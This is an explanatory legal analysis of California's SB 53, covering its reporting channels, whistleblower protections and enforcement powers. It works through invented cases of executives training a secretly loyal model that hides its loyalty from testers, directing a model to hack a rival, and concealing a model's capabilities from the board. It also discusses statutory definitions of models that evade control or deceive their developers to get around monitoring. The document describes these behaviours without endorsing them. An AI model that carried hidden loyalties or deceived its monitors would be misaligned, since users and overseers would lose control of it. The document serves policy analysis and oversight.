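# What California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services can do with an insider's report about a frontier AI company

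## SB 53, the two state offices and how an insider's report reaches them

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the companies that build the largest artificial intelligence models. A companion chapter in the state's Labor Code protects some of those companies' employees when they report dangers or violations. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in a database of AI laws, dates the proposal to 7 January 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Attorney General and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receive the reports the law provides for.

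Most of the law concerns information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes a bargain in which the state trusts AI companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies get ways to verify the companies' claims. An insider's report matters in that scheme because nearly everything else the state receives comes from the company itself.

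### Which companies the law covers

A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification, so a developer can pass the threshold by continuing to work on an older model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, and a company can become one each January because the test uses the previous year's revenue.

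An employee may not be able to tell from public sources whether their employer is a frontier developer. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) does not provide for a public register of frontier developers, and outsiders have to guess at training compute. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, counted only two publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as a large one. CalMatters, a California news outlet, however, gave Google as an example of a company whose employees the law protects. The January count is now old for such a fast-moving field and is probably too low.

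The definition does not depend on where a company has its headquarters. California's reach comes mostly from the industry's presence there. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) put 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies in the state. Many firms on a top-50 list are far too small for SB 53 to cover, so investment is perhaps the better guide. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and San Francisco-based OpenAI. The employee protections apply more narrowly because they are in the Labor Code, which the Institute for Law & AI reads as governing only people whose employment contracts fall under California law. An engineer who works in London for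 a San Francisco company may therefore have no claim under it.

The thresholds could change. The California Department of Technology, a third state body with a small role in the scheme, must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* gives 1 June 2026 as the deadline for public comment. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that the Legislature has to adopt any change.

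### The terms that decide what counts

Catastrophic risk is the central term. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
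- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information already available elsewhere, risks from the federal government's lawful activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

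The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the first three require that someone has been hurt or something destroyed. In the first, someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), or alters or steals them, and death or injury results. In the second, a catastrophic risk comes to pass. In the third, a developer loses control of a model and death or injury results. The fourth, which doesn't require any harm, is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

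These definitions appear in two different versions, one in the Business and Professions Code for companies and one in the Labor Code for employees. The company version covers frontier models, while the employee version covers foundation models, a wider class of general-purpose models with no compute threshold. An employee of a frontier developer can therefore report concerns about one of its smaller models too. In the employee version, theft of weights that causes only property loss also counts as a critical safety incident.

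That last difference affects who is a covered employee, meaning an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Only covered employees are protected for reporting a catastrophic risk where no law has been broken. The Institute for Law & AI describes a broad and a narrow reading of the phrase. If stolen weights are an incident whenever property is lost, then anyone in information security is in some sense responsible for addressing the risk, and a large share of a company's staff could qualify. On a narrow reading, only the safety team qualifies, or only the part of it that works on catastrophic risks. The institute expects that a court may have to decide between them. Until one does, someone in finance or the chief executive's office who finds something alarming has little reason to be sure of being covered.

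A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, the set of protocols by which it manages catastrophic risk. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the company's internal governance, and the risks from its own use of its models. The developer must also comply with the framework, so an employee who sees the company break its published protocols has a specific violation of state law to report. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk is also a violation, unless the company made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

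### The Attorney General and Cal OES

The Attorney General is California's chief law-enforcement officer and is elected separately from the governor. The Attorney General heads the state Department of Justice, which has its own civil lawyers, consumer-protection staff and special agents. Under SB 53, the office receives covered employees' reports, and only the Attorney General can sue for the law's civil penalties. Rob Bonta, the current Attorney General, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, though for public nuisance and unfair business practices (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

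Cal OES is an emergency-management agency under the governor, better known for its work on wildfires and earthquakes. It receives the reports that SB 53 requires from developers, but it cannot sue for penalties under the act. The agency's California Cybersecurity Integration Center hosts the reporting portal on a page about the act (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). In May 2026, Cal OES was also using that page to enrol local governments in a network for sharing cyber-threat information, an example of the center's ordinary work. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) names Xavier Becerra as governor-elect, so the agency will soon answer to a new governor.

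The duties of developers and the protections for employees both began on 1 January 2026. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an anonymised, aggregated annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must produce one on the reports from covered employees that his office has reviewed.

### The routes a report can take

| Who reports | What the report may concern | Where it goes | Protection from retaliation |
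|---|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the issue | Yes, with reasonable cause to believe it |
| Covered employee of a large frontier developer | The same | The company's anonymous internal channel | Good faith opens the channel; the protection still needs reasonable cause |
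| Any employee | A violation of law, including of SB 53 | Any government or law-enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it | Yes, under Labor Code section 1102.5 |
| Any member of the public | A critical safety incident | Cal OES, through the portal | None from SB 53 |
| Frontier developer | Critical safety incidents; large developers also send internal-use summaries | Cal OES | Not applicable |

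A covered employee can report to the Attorney General by contacting the office directly or by calling the state whistleblower hotline. Legislators ordered Cal OES to build a reporting mechanism, but for the Attorney General they only let covered employees use the existing hotline. Under *Labor Code section 1102.7*, as reproduced by Public.Law, the hotline takes calls about possible violations of state or federal law and about breaches of fiduciary duty by a corporation to its shareholders, investors or employees. The Attorney General must then refer each call to "the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation".

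For a breach of SB 53, the appropriate authority is presumably the Attorney General's own office, since nobody else can sue for the penalty. For a danger that breaks no law, the appropriate authority is much harder to identify. It is also unclear what callers to the hotline hear. *Dropping a Dime in California* (2010), a lawyer's post on the blog California Corporate & Securities Law, reported that callers heard a recorded message encouraging employees to notify an appropriate agency. That is weak evidence about 2026, but the number, 1-800-952-5225, is still listed in a California State Auditor notice for 2026–27.

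Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* raised two doubts about the list of recipients. The first was whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. It probably means California's, because the act has the Attorney General report to the Legislature and the governor and sue for state penalties, and it lists federal authorities separately. The second was whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority". This is less clear, and the Institute for Law & AI shares the doubt, so an employee who wants to be safe would go to an agency instead.

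SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to have an internal reporting channel. The company must let covered employees report anonymously, give the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share the report or its response with that person. A covered employee doesn't have to use this channel before going to the state.

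Section 1102.5, the third row of the table, is California's general whistleblower law and much older than SB 53. It covers employees in every industry and job who have reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a law. *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, the California Labor Commissioner's Office's model notice for workplaces, adds that it protects people who refuse to take part in an illegal activity, and people whose employer merely believes that they have reported something or will. *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, by Ganz and Koch, draws the same distinction between the rights of all employees and those of the "select employees" who may report a catastrophic risk as such. Most staff would therefore need to tie what they have seen to a broken rule. A false public statement about safety or an incident that the company never reported would count.

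Anyone can use the Cal OES portal. A submission includes the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Cal OES must review submissions from developers and "may" review those from the public. The form suits events that have already occurred and is a poor fit for a warning about what a company's leaders are planning.

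Contractors and former employees can also use the portal, but SB 53 doesn't protect them, even though AI companies often hire contractors for safety testing. Early drafts protected more people, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. In November 2026 a panel of experts convened by Newsom recommended extending the protections to both groups, Jefferson Public Radio reported. The panel also recommended cutting the deadline for developers' incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December.

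The two offices therefore start with different information about the same incident. Suppose a safety engineer believes that her company lost control of a model, that people were hurt, and that executives concealed it. Her report as a covered employee goes to the Attorney General. The company's incident report, if it filed one, goes to Cal OES, as do its summaries of the risks from internal use. The Institute for Law & AI finds it "perhaps unusual" that covered employees cannot report a catastrophic risk to Cal OES under the new provisions. They can still report a violation of law to Cal OES, because section 1102.5 protects such reports to any government agency. Either office may send incident reports and covered employees' reports to other state agencies, but the act doesn't require the two offices to compare what they hold.

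### What evidence there is

Outsiders cannot read insiders' reports because SB 53 exempts them from the California Public Records Act. The annual reports will not identify individual cases, so any account of what the two offices can do with an insider's report has to rely on less direct material.

The text of the statutes is the firmest evidence. It establishes what each office must do, may do and has no stated power to do. It cannot show whether anyone will use a power, and courts have yet to interpret some of its terms. The drafting record, such as the California Legislature (2025) analysis of the bill as amended on 5 September, shows which powers and protections legislators considered and dropped. It contains less about their reasons, and the San Francisco Public Press reported that the bill's own sponsor could not recall key details of the last-minute changes.

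Budgets and staffing records help show how much the two offices can do. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and a lead author of the expert report behind SB 53, told CalMatters that the law's effectiveness depends heavily on the agencies that enforce it and on their resources. Past enforcement shows which laws an Attorney General uses and how quickly, but most of the known cases began with events that were already public, and acting on a confidential accusation against a chief executive is different. Joint action by several states and federal challenges to state AI law help show how much help or resistance California could expect. Election and campaign-finance records can show who supports an Attorney General but are poor evidence of why he opens or drops a case.

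Expert commentary fills some of the gaps, but much of it comes from people with a stake in the outcome. Of the contributors to the Carnegie report, one now works at Cal OES, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI.

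## Whether a warning about a leadership power grab is a protected disclosure

A leadership power grab is an attempt by a company's leaders to use its models to gain power they have no legitimate claim to. SB 53 doesn't mention power grabs, so an employee who reports one has protection only if the report reveals either a danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of law. A power grab fits the first category badly because the definitions mostly concern weapons and models acting on their own, while in a power grab a person gives the orders. A violation of law is usually easier to show, and every employee has protection for reporting one. But early in a power grab, the leaders may not have broken any law.

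### Reporting a danger to the public

Section 1107.1(a)(1) of the Labor Code lets a covered employee report a danger when nobody has broken a law. The danger must be "specific and substantial" and come from a catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk is hard to satisfy, so a warning about a coup may not qualify, even though it seems like the kind of report this provision is for.

The definition counts only casualties (more than 50) and property damage (over $1 billion). Rigging an election or taking over a government department does not count by itself, so even a complete takeover falls outside the definition if it reaches neither threshold. The property threshold may be easier to reach. The part of SB 53 that regulates companies defines property as "tangible or intangible", which would include software. The whistleblower chapter has no such definition, though a court could apply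 the same one.

The harm must also arise from a single incident. The Institute for Law & AI says, for example, that a model that threatens hundreds of deaths through separate channels at different times might not qualify. A power grab would probably be even harder to treat as a single incident, because leaders would gain control through many steps, most of them harmless on their own, and an insider might see only one or two.

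The definition also covers some things the model itself does. Expert-level help in making a biological weapon counts whether or not a human is supervising, so an executive who used a model that way would fall within the definition. Cyberattacks and the other listed crimes count only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The institute concludes that the act doesn't cover a cyberattack, murder or theft that a human directs the model to commit, at any scale.

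A company's lawyers would probably read it that way, and a court may well agree. But one can argue the opposite, because the statute refers to oversight and supervision, never to direction. If an executive gave a model a goal on Monday and didn't look at it again until Friday, while the model picked its own targets and methods, the executive would have directed the model without supervising it. SB 53 also requires courts to construe it liberally. An employee with logs of an unattended run would have a reasonable case, but one who watched the executive approve each step would not. Many of the crimes one would expect in a power grab, such as bribery, election fraud and unlawful surveillance, aren't on the list.

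Protection is less certain when the federal government is involved. Because of the exclusion for lawful federal activity, an employee whose leaders were working with federal officials would need grounds to think the activity was unlawful. The act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. That could matter at companies with military work. The San Francisco Public Press noted that the Defense Department announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, shortly before legislators added the exclusion for federal activity.

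### Whether a secretly loyal model is "evading control"

An insider might accuse someone of training a model to serve one executive's interests and to hide this from everyone else. The remaining kind of conduct in the definition, a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", is the most likely to cover this accusation.

A company would reply that the model has not evaded its developer's control, because the company is the developer and acts through its leaders, and the model is doing what a leader had it trained to do. On that view, the words describe a model that escapes human control, not one that a single person tightly controls.

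The employee has two answers. The first is that a company is more than its chief executive. It also has a board, approval procedures and staff who test its models, and a model built to deceive all of them is outside the company's control in any ordinary sense. This answer is weakened by section 1107.1(a)(1), which requires the danger to come from the developer's own activities. The employee would have to argue that training and releasing the model are the company's activities but that the executive's secret instructions are not the company's instructions, which is coherent but awkward to argue.

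The other answer is stronger and relies on the words "or user". A hospital or government agency that uses the model believes it controls what the model does. If the model is secretly following someone else's instructions, it is evading the user's control, regardless of who speaks for the developer.

Either way, the employee has to connect the loyalty to mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage in one incident. The connection is plausible for a model that will run inside weapons systems or a power grid. It is much harder to make for an office assistant that quietly passes customers' secrets to the chief executive, even though the executive could gain a lot of power that way.

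### Reporting a violation of law

Two provisions protect reports of violations, and neither has a casualty threshold. Section 1107.1(a)(2) protects covered employees who report a violation of the duties SB 53 places on developers. Section 1102.5, the general whistleblower law, protects any employee who reports a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024). Section 1102.5 doesn't list foreign law, so a breach of European AI rules wouldn't be enough by itself.

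The most useful rules for this purpose may be ones the company wrote. A large frontier developer must comply with its published frontier AI framework, and four of the topics in the framework bear on what leaders do:

- the internal governance that makes sure the company follows its own processes;
- the review of risk assessments before the company uses a model extensively in-house;
- the management of catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that get around oversight;
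- the security of unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties".

Executives are internal parties, and training a hidden loyalty into a model modifies its weights. Whether the modification is unauthorised depends on the company's framework. A chief executive who bypasses one of two officers required to approve every training run has broken the framework, but he may have broken nothing if it lets him approve runs alone. SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to each topic but leaves most of the substance to the company, so two engineers who report identical conduct at different companies could get different protection. It would help an employee thinking of reporting to read their own company's framework closely first.

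False statements are another possible violation. The ban covers statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, statements about compliance with their own frameworks. If the narrow definition of catastrophic risk excludes misuse by executives, a false public assurance that no executive could misuse the company's models may not count as a statement about catastrophic risk. An employee of a large developer would do better to show that the assurance misdescribed the company's compliance with its framework.

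Section 1102.5 also covers reports of ordinary crime and fraud, and much of a power grab would probably be one or the other. But it has two gaps that matter to someone who learns of a plan early.

The first gap is timing, because the information must disclose "a violation", and an order that nobody has carried out may not be one yet unless giving it was already a crime. Section 1102.5 also protects people who refuse to take part in something that "would result in" a violation. But that part of the section doesn't contain the phrase "reasonable cause to believe", so an engineer who is wrong about the law may be in a weaker position after refusing an order than after reporting it.

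The second gap is that section 1102.5 doesn't apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets or lawyer-client communications. Training code and model weights are among an AI company's most valuable trade secrets, so an employee who describes what happened is much safer than one who hands over files. An in-house lawyer who learns of a scheme from a client conversation may have no claim under the section. Section 1107.1 has no equivalent exception, so an employee has good reason to want to be covered by it even when reporting a plain violation.

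### What the employee has to believe

Both sections require "reasonable cause to believe", so an employee who turns out to be wrong is still protected if the belief was reasonable given what they knew. The statute does not require proof of how much damage a risk would cause. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a transparency group, overstated the burden when she told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would have to prove this and would need a "crystal ball". The Institute for Law & AI describes the standard as generally friendly to whistleblowers and the same as in existing California law.

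The obstacle is the reasonable-belief requirement. Tech Policy Press objected that a whistleblower has to show a risk that is foreseeable, material and enormous, which is unusual in whistleblower law. The institute similarly complains that the wording suggests a risk of 49 deaths isn't bad enough to report, and that employees who can't do the calculation may keep quiet. New York's law, by comparison, covers significant harm to even one person.

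The San Francisco Public Press also reported that in most cases employees have protection only after someone has been hurt. This seems to misread the statute's list of critical safety incidents as a list of what employees may report, when it determines which employees are covered. A covered employee may report a danger before it causes any harm. Wiener told the paper he thought the protection applied "before or after" harm, and the statute's text supports that reading.

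An accusation of a power grab is also harder to support because it involves a claim about motive. An insider typically sees an odd entry in an access log or a strange instruction in a training file and has to infer what somebody intended. Motive often doesn't matter in establishing a violation, because a chief executive who skips a required approval has broken the framework whether he was trying to seize power or was in a hurry. An employee may therefore have a stronger case if they report the skipped approval, with the evidence for it, and mention the suspected motive separately.

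### Who counts as a covered employee

"Covered employee" can be read broadly, to include information security staff, or narrowly, to mean only the safety team. The Institute for Law & AI leans towards the broad reading and considers most employees whose work relates to AI safety "likely" covered. Tech Policy Press calls the definition "quite narrow". *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, by Greenberg Traurig, a law firm writing for employers, takes a position between these two, describing covered employees as those involved in risk assessment, safety management or incident response.

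Each reading has some legal support. SB 53's instruction to construe it liberally favours the broad reading, as does the California Supreme Court's practice of reading the Labor Code in employees' favour, which Liu (2023) restated for the court in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc*. The drafting history favours the narrow reading. Legislators replaced much wider wording in September 2025, and Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a co-sponsor of the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that companies feared too many people would use the protections unfairly. A court might hesitate to read a deliberate limit so broadly that it has no effect. No court is known to have ruled on the phrase, or on section 1107.1 at all.

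The people best placed to notice a power grab work in different parts of a company. A security engineer who monitors access to model weights is covered on the broad reading but perhaps not on the narrow one. A researcher who trains models is in a similar position unless safety is part of the job. A chief executive's assistant is probably not covered on either reading. Seniority doesn't disqualify anyone, so a head of safety who falls out with the other executives is covered as long as they are an employee.

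A frontier developer must notify covered employees of their rights, either by posting a notice at work or by sending each of them a written notice every year and having them acknowledge it. A company that sent an engineer the individual notice would find it harder to argue later that she wasn't covered.

Neither section covers independent contractors or, the San Francisco Public Press reported, board members, although a director could well be the first to suspect a colleague. The institute thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that they are really an employee. Greenberg Traurig suggests that AI developers check their contractors' practices too, because California defines employees and joint employers broadly. Section 1102.5 also counts a "client employer", roughly a business that gets its workers through a labour supplier, as an employer.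 Agency workers who report a violation may therefore have a claim against the AI company as well as the agency, but self-employed consultants do not have this route.

### Case one: a chief executive orders a hidden loyalty

In the first of three invented cases, the chief executive of a large frontier developer tells a small team to train the next model to obey him above everyone else and to hide this from the company's testers. A researcher on the team wants to stop it.

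If the company is about to supply the model to an army, the researcher can fairly argue that the model poses a danger, because it would evade its users' control and one hidden command could kill many people. This argument would protect her only if she is a covered employee. If the model is an ordinary commercial product, she should look for a violation. She would have one if the company's framework restricts who may change the weights. She might also have one if the transparency report that the company must publish when it releases the model gives a misleading account of the model's risks. Selling customers a product that secretly works for someone else may also break the Unfair Competition Law, California's statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Since that is a state statute, section 1102.5 would protect any employee who reported the breach, covered or not.

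Either section protects her if she goes to the Attorney General. Under the *Kolla's* decision, section 1102.5 also protects her if she confronts the chief executive. In that case, a nightclub bartender complained to the owner about unpaid wages, and he fired her and threatened to report her to immigration authorities. A lower court held that telling a wrongdoer about his own wrongdoing is not a disclosure. The California Supreme Court disagreed, and Justice Liu's opinion cited with approval an earlier case in which section 1102.5 protected an assistant sheriff who had confronted the county sheriff. Section 1107.1 also uses the word "disclosing", so the same rule probably applies there. Confronting the chief executive would take courage, and it would give the chief executive time to hide the evidence.

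Whether the law protects the insider depends largely on when she acts. Before anyone trains the model, there may be no violation to report, and a report of danger would be about a model that doesn't exist yet. If she refuses to do the work and the company fires her, she would have to show that the training would have broken a statute or regulation.

### Case two: leaders direct a model to hack a rival

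In this case, executives at an AI company instruct a model to copy research from a competitor's network, and an engineer finds the logs.

This is a weak danger report. Humans directed the attack, and if they also supervised it, it falls outside the definition. It's also doubtful that the damage qualifies, because the rival still has the files the model copied, and a drop in the rival's valuation doesn't count. The case is the strongest of the three as a report of a violation. Breaking into someone else's computers is a crime under federal and California law, so section 1102.5 protects the engineer whatever their job. They can tell the FBI, the local police, the Attorney General, Cal OES, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

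An insider can't safely tell the rival company, because neither section mentions disclosure to a victim, another company or the press. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent. An engineer who phones a friend at the rival may lose the protection they would have had if they had called the police.

The engineer could still be wrong about the facts. Companies sometimes hire each other to test their defences, and logs of an agreed test could look much like logs of an attack. The engineer doesn't have to rule out a test completely, but their belief would be harder to defend as reasonable if they hadn't made obvious checks. If a federal agency were involved, the operation might not be a crime, because it could have lawful federal authority.

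### Case three: leaders conceal a model's capabilities from the board

In this case, tests show that an unreleased model is far more capable than expected. The chief executive and two colleagues keep the results from the directors so that they can use the model themselves, and an employee who ran the tests knows about it.

Whether the definition applies depends on what the model can do, because concealment isn't something the model does. If the model can give expert-level help with a biological weapon, a covered employee could argue that leaving it in the hands of three unsupervised people creates a foreseeable risk. The definition doesn't cover exceptional skill at persuasion or making money.

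Whether there is a violation depends on what else the leaders did. SB 53 may not cover lying to one's own board, even though that sounds like the plainest wrong in all three cases. The act's ban on false statements isn't limited to public ones, so on its face it could cover a statement to the board. But the ban applies to statements by the developer, and a court might well see an executive who misleads the board as deceiving the developer, not speaking for it. A breach of the framework is a better basis for a violation, if the framework promises that the board will see test results. The duty to publish a transparency report arises on deployment, so it can't be the basis while the model is unreleased.

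The state whistleblower hotline accepts reports of breaches of fiduciary duty, the duty of loyalty and care that officers and directors owe a corporation, but an employee who makes such a report could still have to argue that the law protects it. Section 1102.5 protects reports of violated statutes, rules and regulations, and much of the law of fiduciary duty comes from court decisions. If the leaders also misled investors, securities law would give the employee a stronger claim to protection.

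The internal channel may be worth using for this employee, since its quarterly reports go to the directors and can bypass the accused executives, but three months is a long time to wait. The institute adds that the statute would allow the legal department, or even an executive who might be the subject of a report, to run the channel, and that a company could probably identify who had made a report. If the employee goes straight to an outside director instead, that director acting alone may not be "a person with authority over" the employee, even though the board as a whole has authority over everyone in the company.

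### If the company retaliates

A company that fires a whistleblower will usually give another reason, often poor performance. California law makes that defence difficult. The employee has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have fired the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

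In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (Kruger, 2022), the California Supreme Court unanimously held that an employee suing under section 1102.5 doesn't have to prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. The employee can meet the initial burden even when legitimate reasons also contributed to the employer's decision. Wallen Lawson, a paint salesman, had used his employer's ethics hotline to complain that his supervisor ordered him to mix unpopular paints in the wrong shade so that a retailer would have to discount them. The company later fired him, saying he had missed his targets, and a federal trial court dismissed his claim because he couldn't prove pretext. Section 1107.1 uses almost the same words as section 1102.5, so courts will very likely treat it the same way.

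A court can issue a temporary injunction before trial, such as an order reinstating the employee, if there is reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated. The court must also consider whether denying the injunction would discourage others from speaking up. The injunction stays in force while the company appeals, but it only protects the employee and doesn't affect the AI model. Employees who sue under section 1102.5 can ask for the same kind of injunction (LegalFix, *CA Labor Code § 1102.61*, 2019).

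The fixed penalty for retaliation is small. Section 1102.5 allows up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, and since 2024 the money has gone to the employee. That is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for a large frontier developer. The $1 million penalties in SB 53 don't apply to retaliation. The $10,000 penalty may not always apply either, because it is for violations of "this section", meaning section 1102.5. An employee punished for reporting a danger that didn't involve a legal violation would be relying on section 1107.1, which sets no penalty.

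Damages are the larger threat to a company. Kruger confirmed that an employee can sue for them under the older law. It is less clear whether an employee can do so under section 1107.1, which mentions attorney's fees and injunctions but not back pay or compensation. Greenberg Traurig tells employers to expect damages claims anyway, while Tech Policy Press predicts litigation over what employees can recover. Tech Policy Press also notes that SB 53 permits arbitration agreements, which could move a dispute out of open court, and that a fired employee may have an ordinary claim for wrongful discharge. SB 53's remedies add to those under other California laws, so a sensible employee would plead every available claim.

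Confidentiality agreements are less of an obstacle than they used to be, because a frontier developer may not enter into a contract that stops a covered employee from making a protected report under either section. But SB 53 doesn't mention equity, which makes up most of the wealth of many AI company staff. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate committee in 2024 that departing staff who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement stood to lose all their equity. Taking back shares because someone went to the Attorney General looks like retaliation, but the act doesn't define the term.

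The closest pending case is against xAI and SpaceX. Devin Kim, an engineer who led work on tools for training xAI's Grok chatbot, sued both companies in Santa Clara County in June 2026. According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, he alleges that xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba fired him to silence complaints about safety and bias, shortly before Kim was due to present his findings. Kim also accuses Ba of overriding Elon Musk's instructions on safety, so the case may provide some evidence of how a court treats a leader who acts against another's orders. The companies had not commented when the article appeared. *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a law firm's post, analyses the claim under section 1102.5. Ba dismissed Kim in September 2025, more than three months before SB 53's protections began, so the court is unlikely to decide who counts as a covered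 employee under that law.

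## What SB 53 lets the state do after it receives a report

SB 53 requires very little of the two offices after they receive an insider's report. Cal OES has to review the incident reports that developers send it, and the Attorney General has to publish anonymised information about covered employees' reports once a year. The Attorney General can also sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation, but neither office can use SB 53 to stop a model. This is the act's only penalty for breaking its safety and disclosure rules.

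### What each office must do and what it may do

The difference between "shall" and "may" matters because a court can order a public office to carry out a duty but will rarely tell it how to use its discretion.

| Step | Cal OES | Attorney General |
|---|---|---|
| Review a developer's incident report | Shall | No duty |
| Review an incident report from the public | May | No duty |
| Review a developer's internal-use summary | No duty | No duty |
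| Review a covered employee's report | No duty | No duty |
| Investigate, or reply to the person who reported | No duty | No duty |
| Pass reports to other parts of government | May | May |
| Produce an annual report from 2027 | Shall, on incidents | Shall, on covered employees' reports |
| Sue for a penalty | Cannot | Can, but no duty |

The California Legislature didn't define "review" in section 22757.13(d) or set a deadline for it. An official who reads a developer's incident report and files it away has probably complied with the section.

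Under the same subsection, Cal OES must review an incident report from a company but may leave unread one that an employee submits through the public portal, even if the company's leaders are concealing the incident. This discretion is sensible because anyone can use the portal, and having to review every complaint about a chatbot would leave less time for serious ones. An employee can make a review more likely by including details that only an insider would know, but those details may also help the company identify who wrote the report.

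The annual report that section 22757.14(d) requires from the Attorney General covers only the employee reports his office has "reviewed" since the previous annual report. If 40 covered employees wrote to the office and it reviewed three of the letters, the annual report would have to cover only those three, and legislators might never learn about the other 37. Legislators would also learn little from a report on so few cases, because the office must keep employees' identities confidential and can't say much about two or three cases without identifying someone.

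SB 53 doesn't require the Attorney General to investigate a covered employee's report or reply to the employee. The hotline law requires calls to be referred, but it doesn't require anyone to investigate them. A large frontier developer must send monthly updates to an employee who uses its internal channel, so an insider could hear more from the company they are accusing than from the state. An employee who gets no reply from the Attorney General can't tell whether the office is investigating or has done nothing. SB 53 also protects reports to a federal authority, and the employee can report to both without waiting for a reply from either.

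### Whom the Attorney General can fine, and for what

Section 22757.15 lets the Attorney General, and nobody else, sue for a civil penalty. The defendant has to be a large frontier developer that has done one of four things:

- failed to publish or send a document the act requires, or produced one that doesn't meet the requirements;
- made a materially false or misleading statement of the kind the act bans;
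- failed to report a critical safety incident on time;
- failed to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

An insider's report is most useful to the Attorney General when the public can't see the violation. Anyone can see online that a company hasn't published a framework, but he would usually need help from inside to learn that a company had broken its framework, hidden an incident or left something out of a summary it sent to Cal OES.

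Smaller frontier developers have duties under the act but face no fine for violating them. A company with $400 million in revenue must report critical safety incidents and must not mislead people about catastrophic risk, but the penalties in section 22757.15 don't apply if it violates either duty. This gap could matter for a new company that has raised billions of dollars and trained a very capable model but has few customers. A fast-growing company might also avoid fines until the January after its revenue passes $500 million.

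The fine also applies only to the company, so a chief executive who ordered the violation owes nothing personally under this section.

A few duties carry no fine, even for large developers. The act requires them to review their frameworks every year and to keep unredacted versions of published documents for five years, but neither duty is on the list of four failures. A company that skipped its annual review would be liable only if doing so also broke a promise in its framework or left it with a noncompliant document. The duties to notify covered employees of their rights and to run an anonymous internal channel are in the Labor Code, so this penalty doesn't cover them either.

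SB 53 applies differently to the three invented cases from the previous section. The chief executive who orders a hidden loyalty exposes the company to a fine if he bypasses a safeguard in its framework, or if the company publishes a misleading transparency report. The executives who direct a model to hack a rival have committed a crime, but SB 53 provides no fine for it unless they also broke the framework. The leaders who hide a model's capabilities from the board may have overlooked a reporting duty. If their tests amounted to an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, the company owes Cal OES a summary and could be fined up to $1 million for leaving the results out.

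### A danger that breaks no rule

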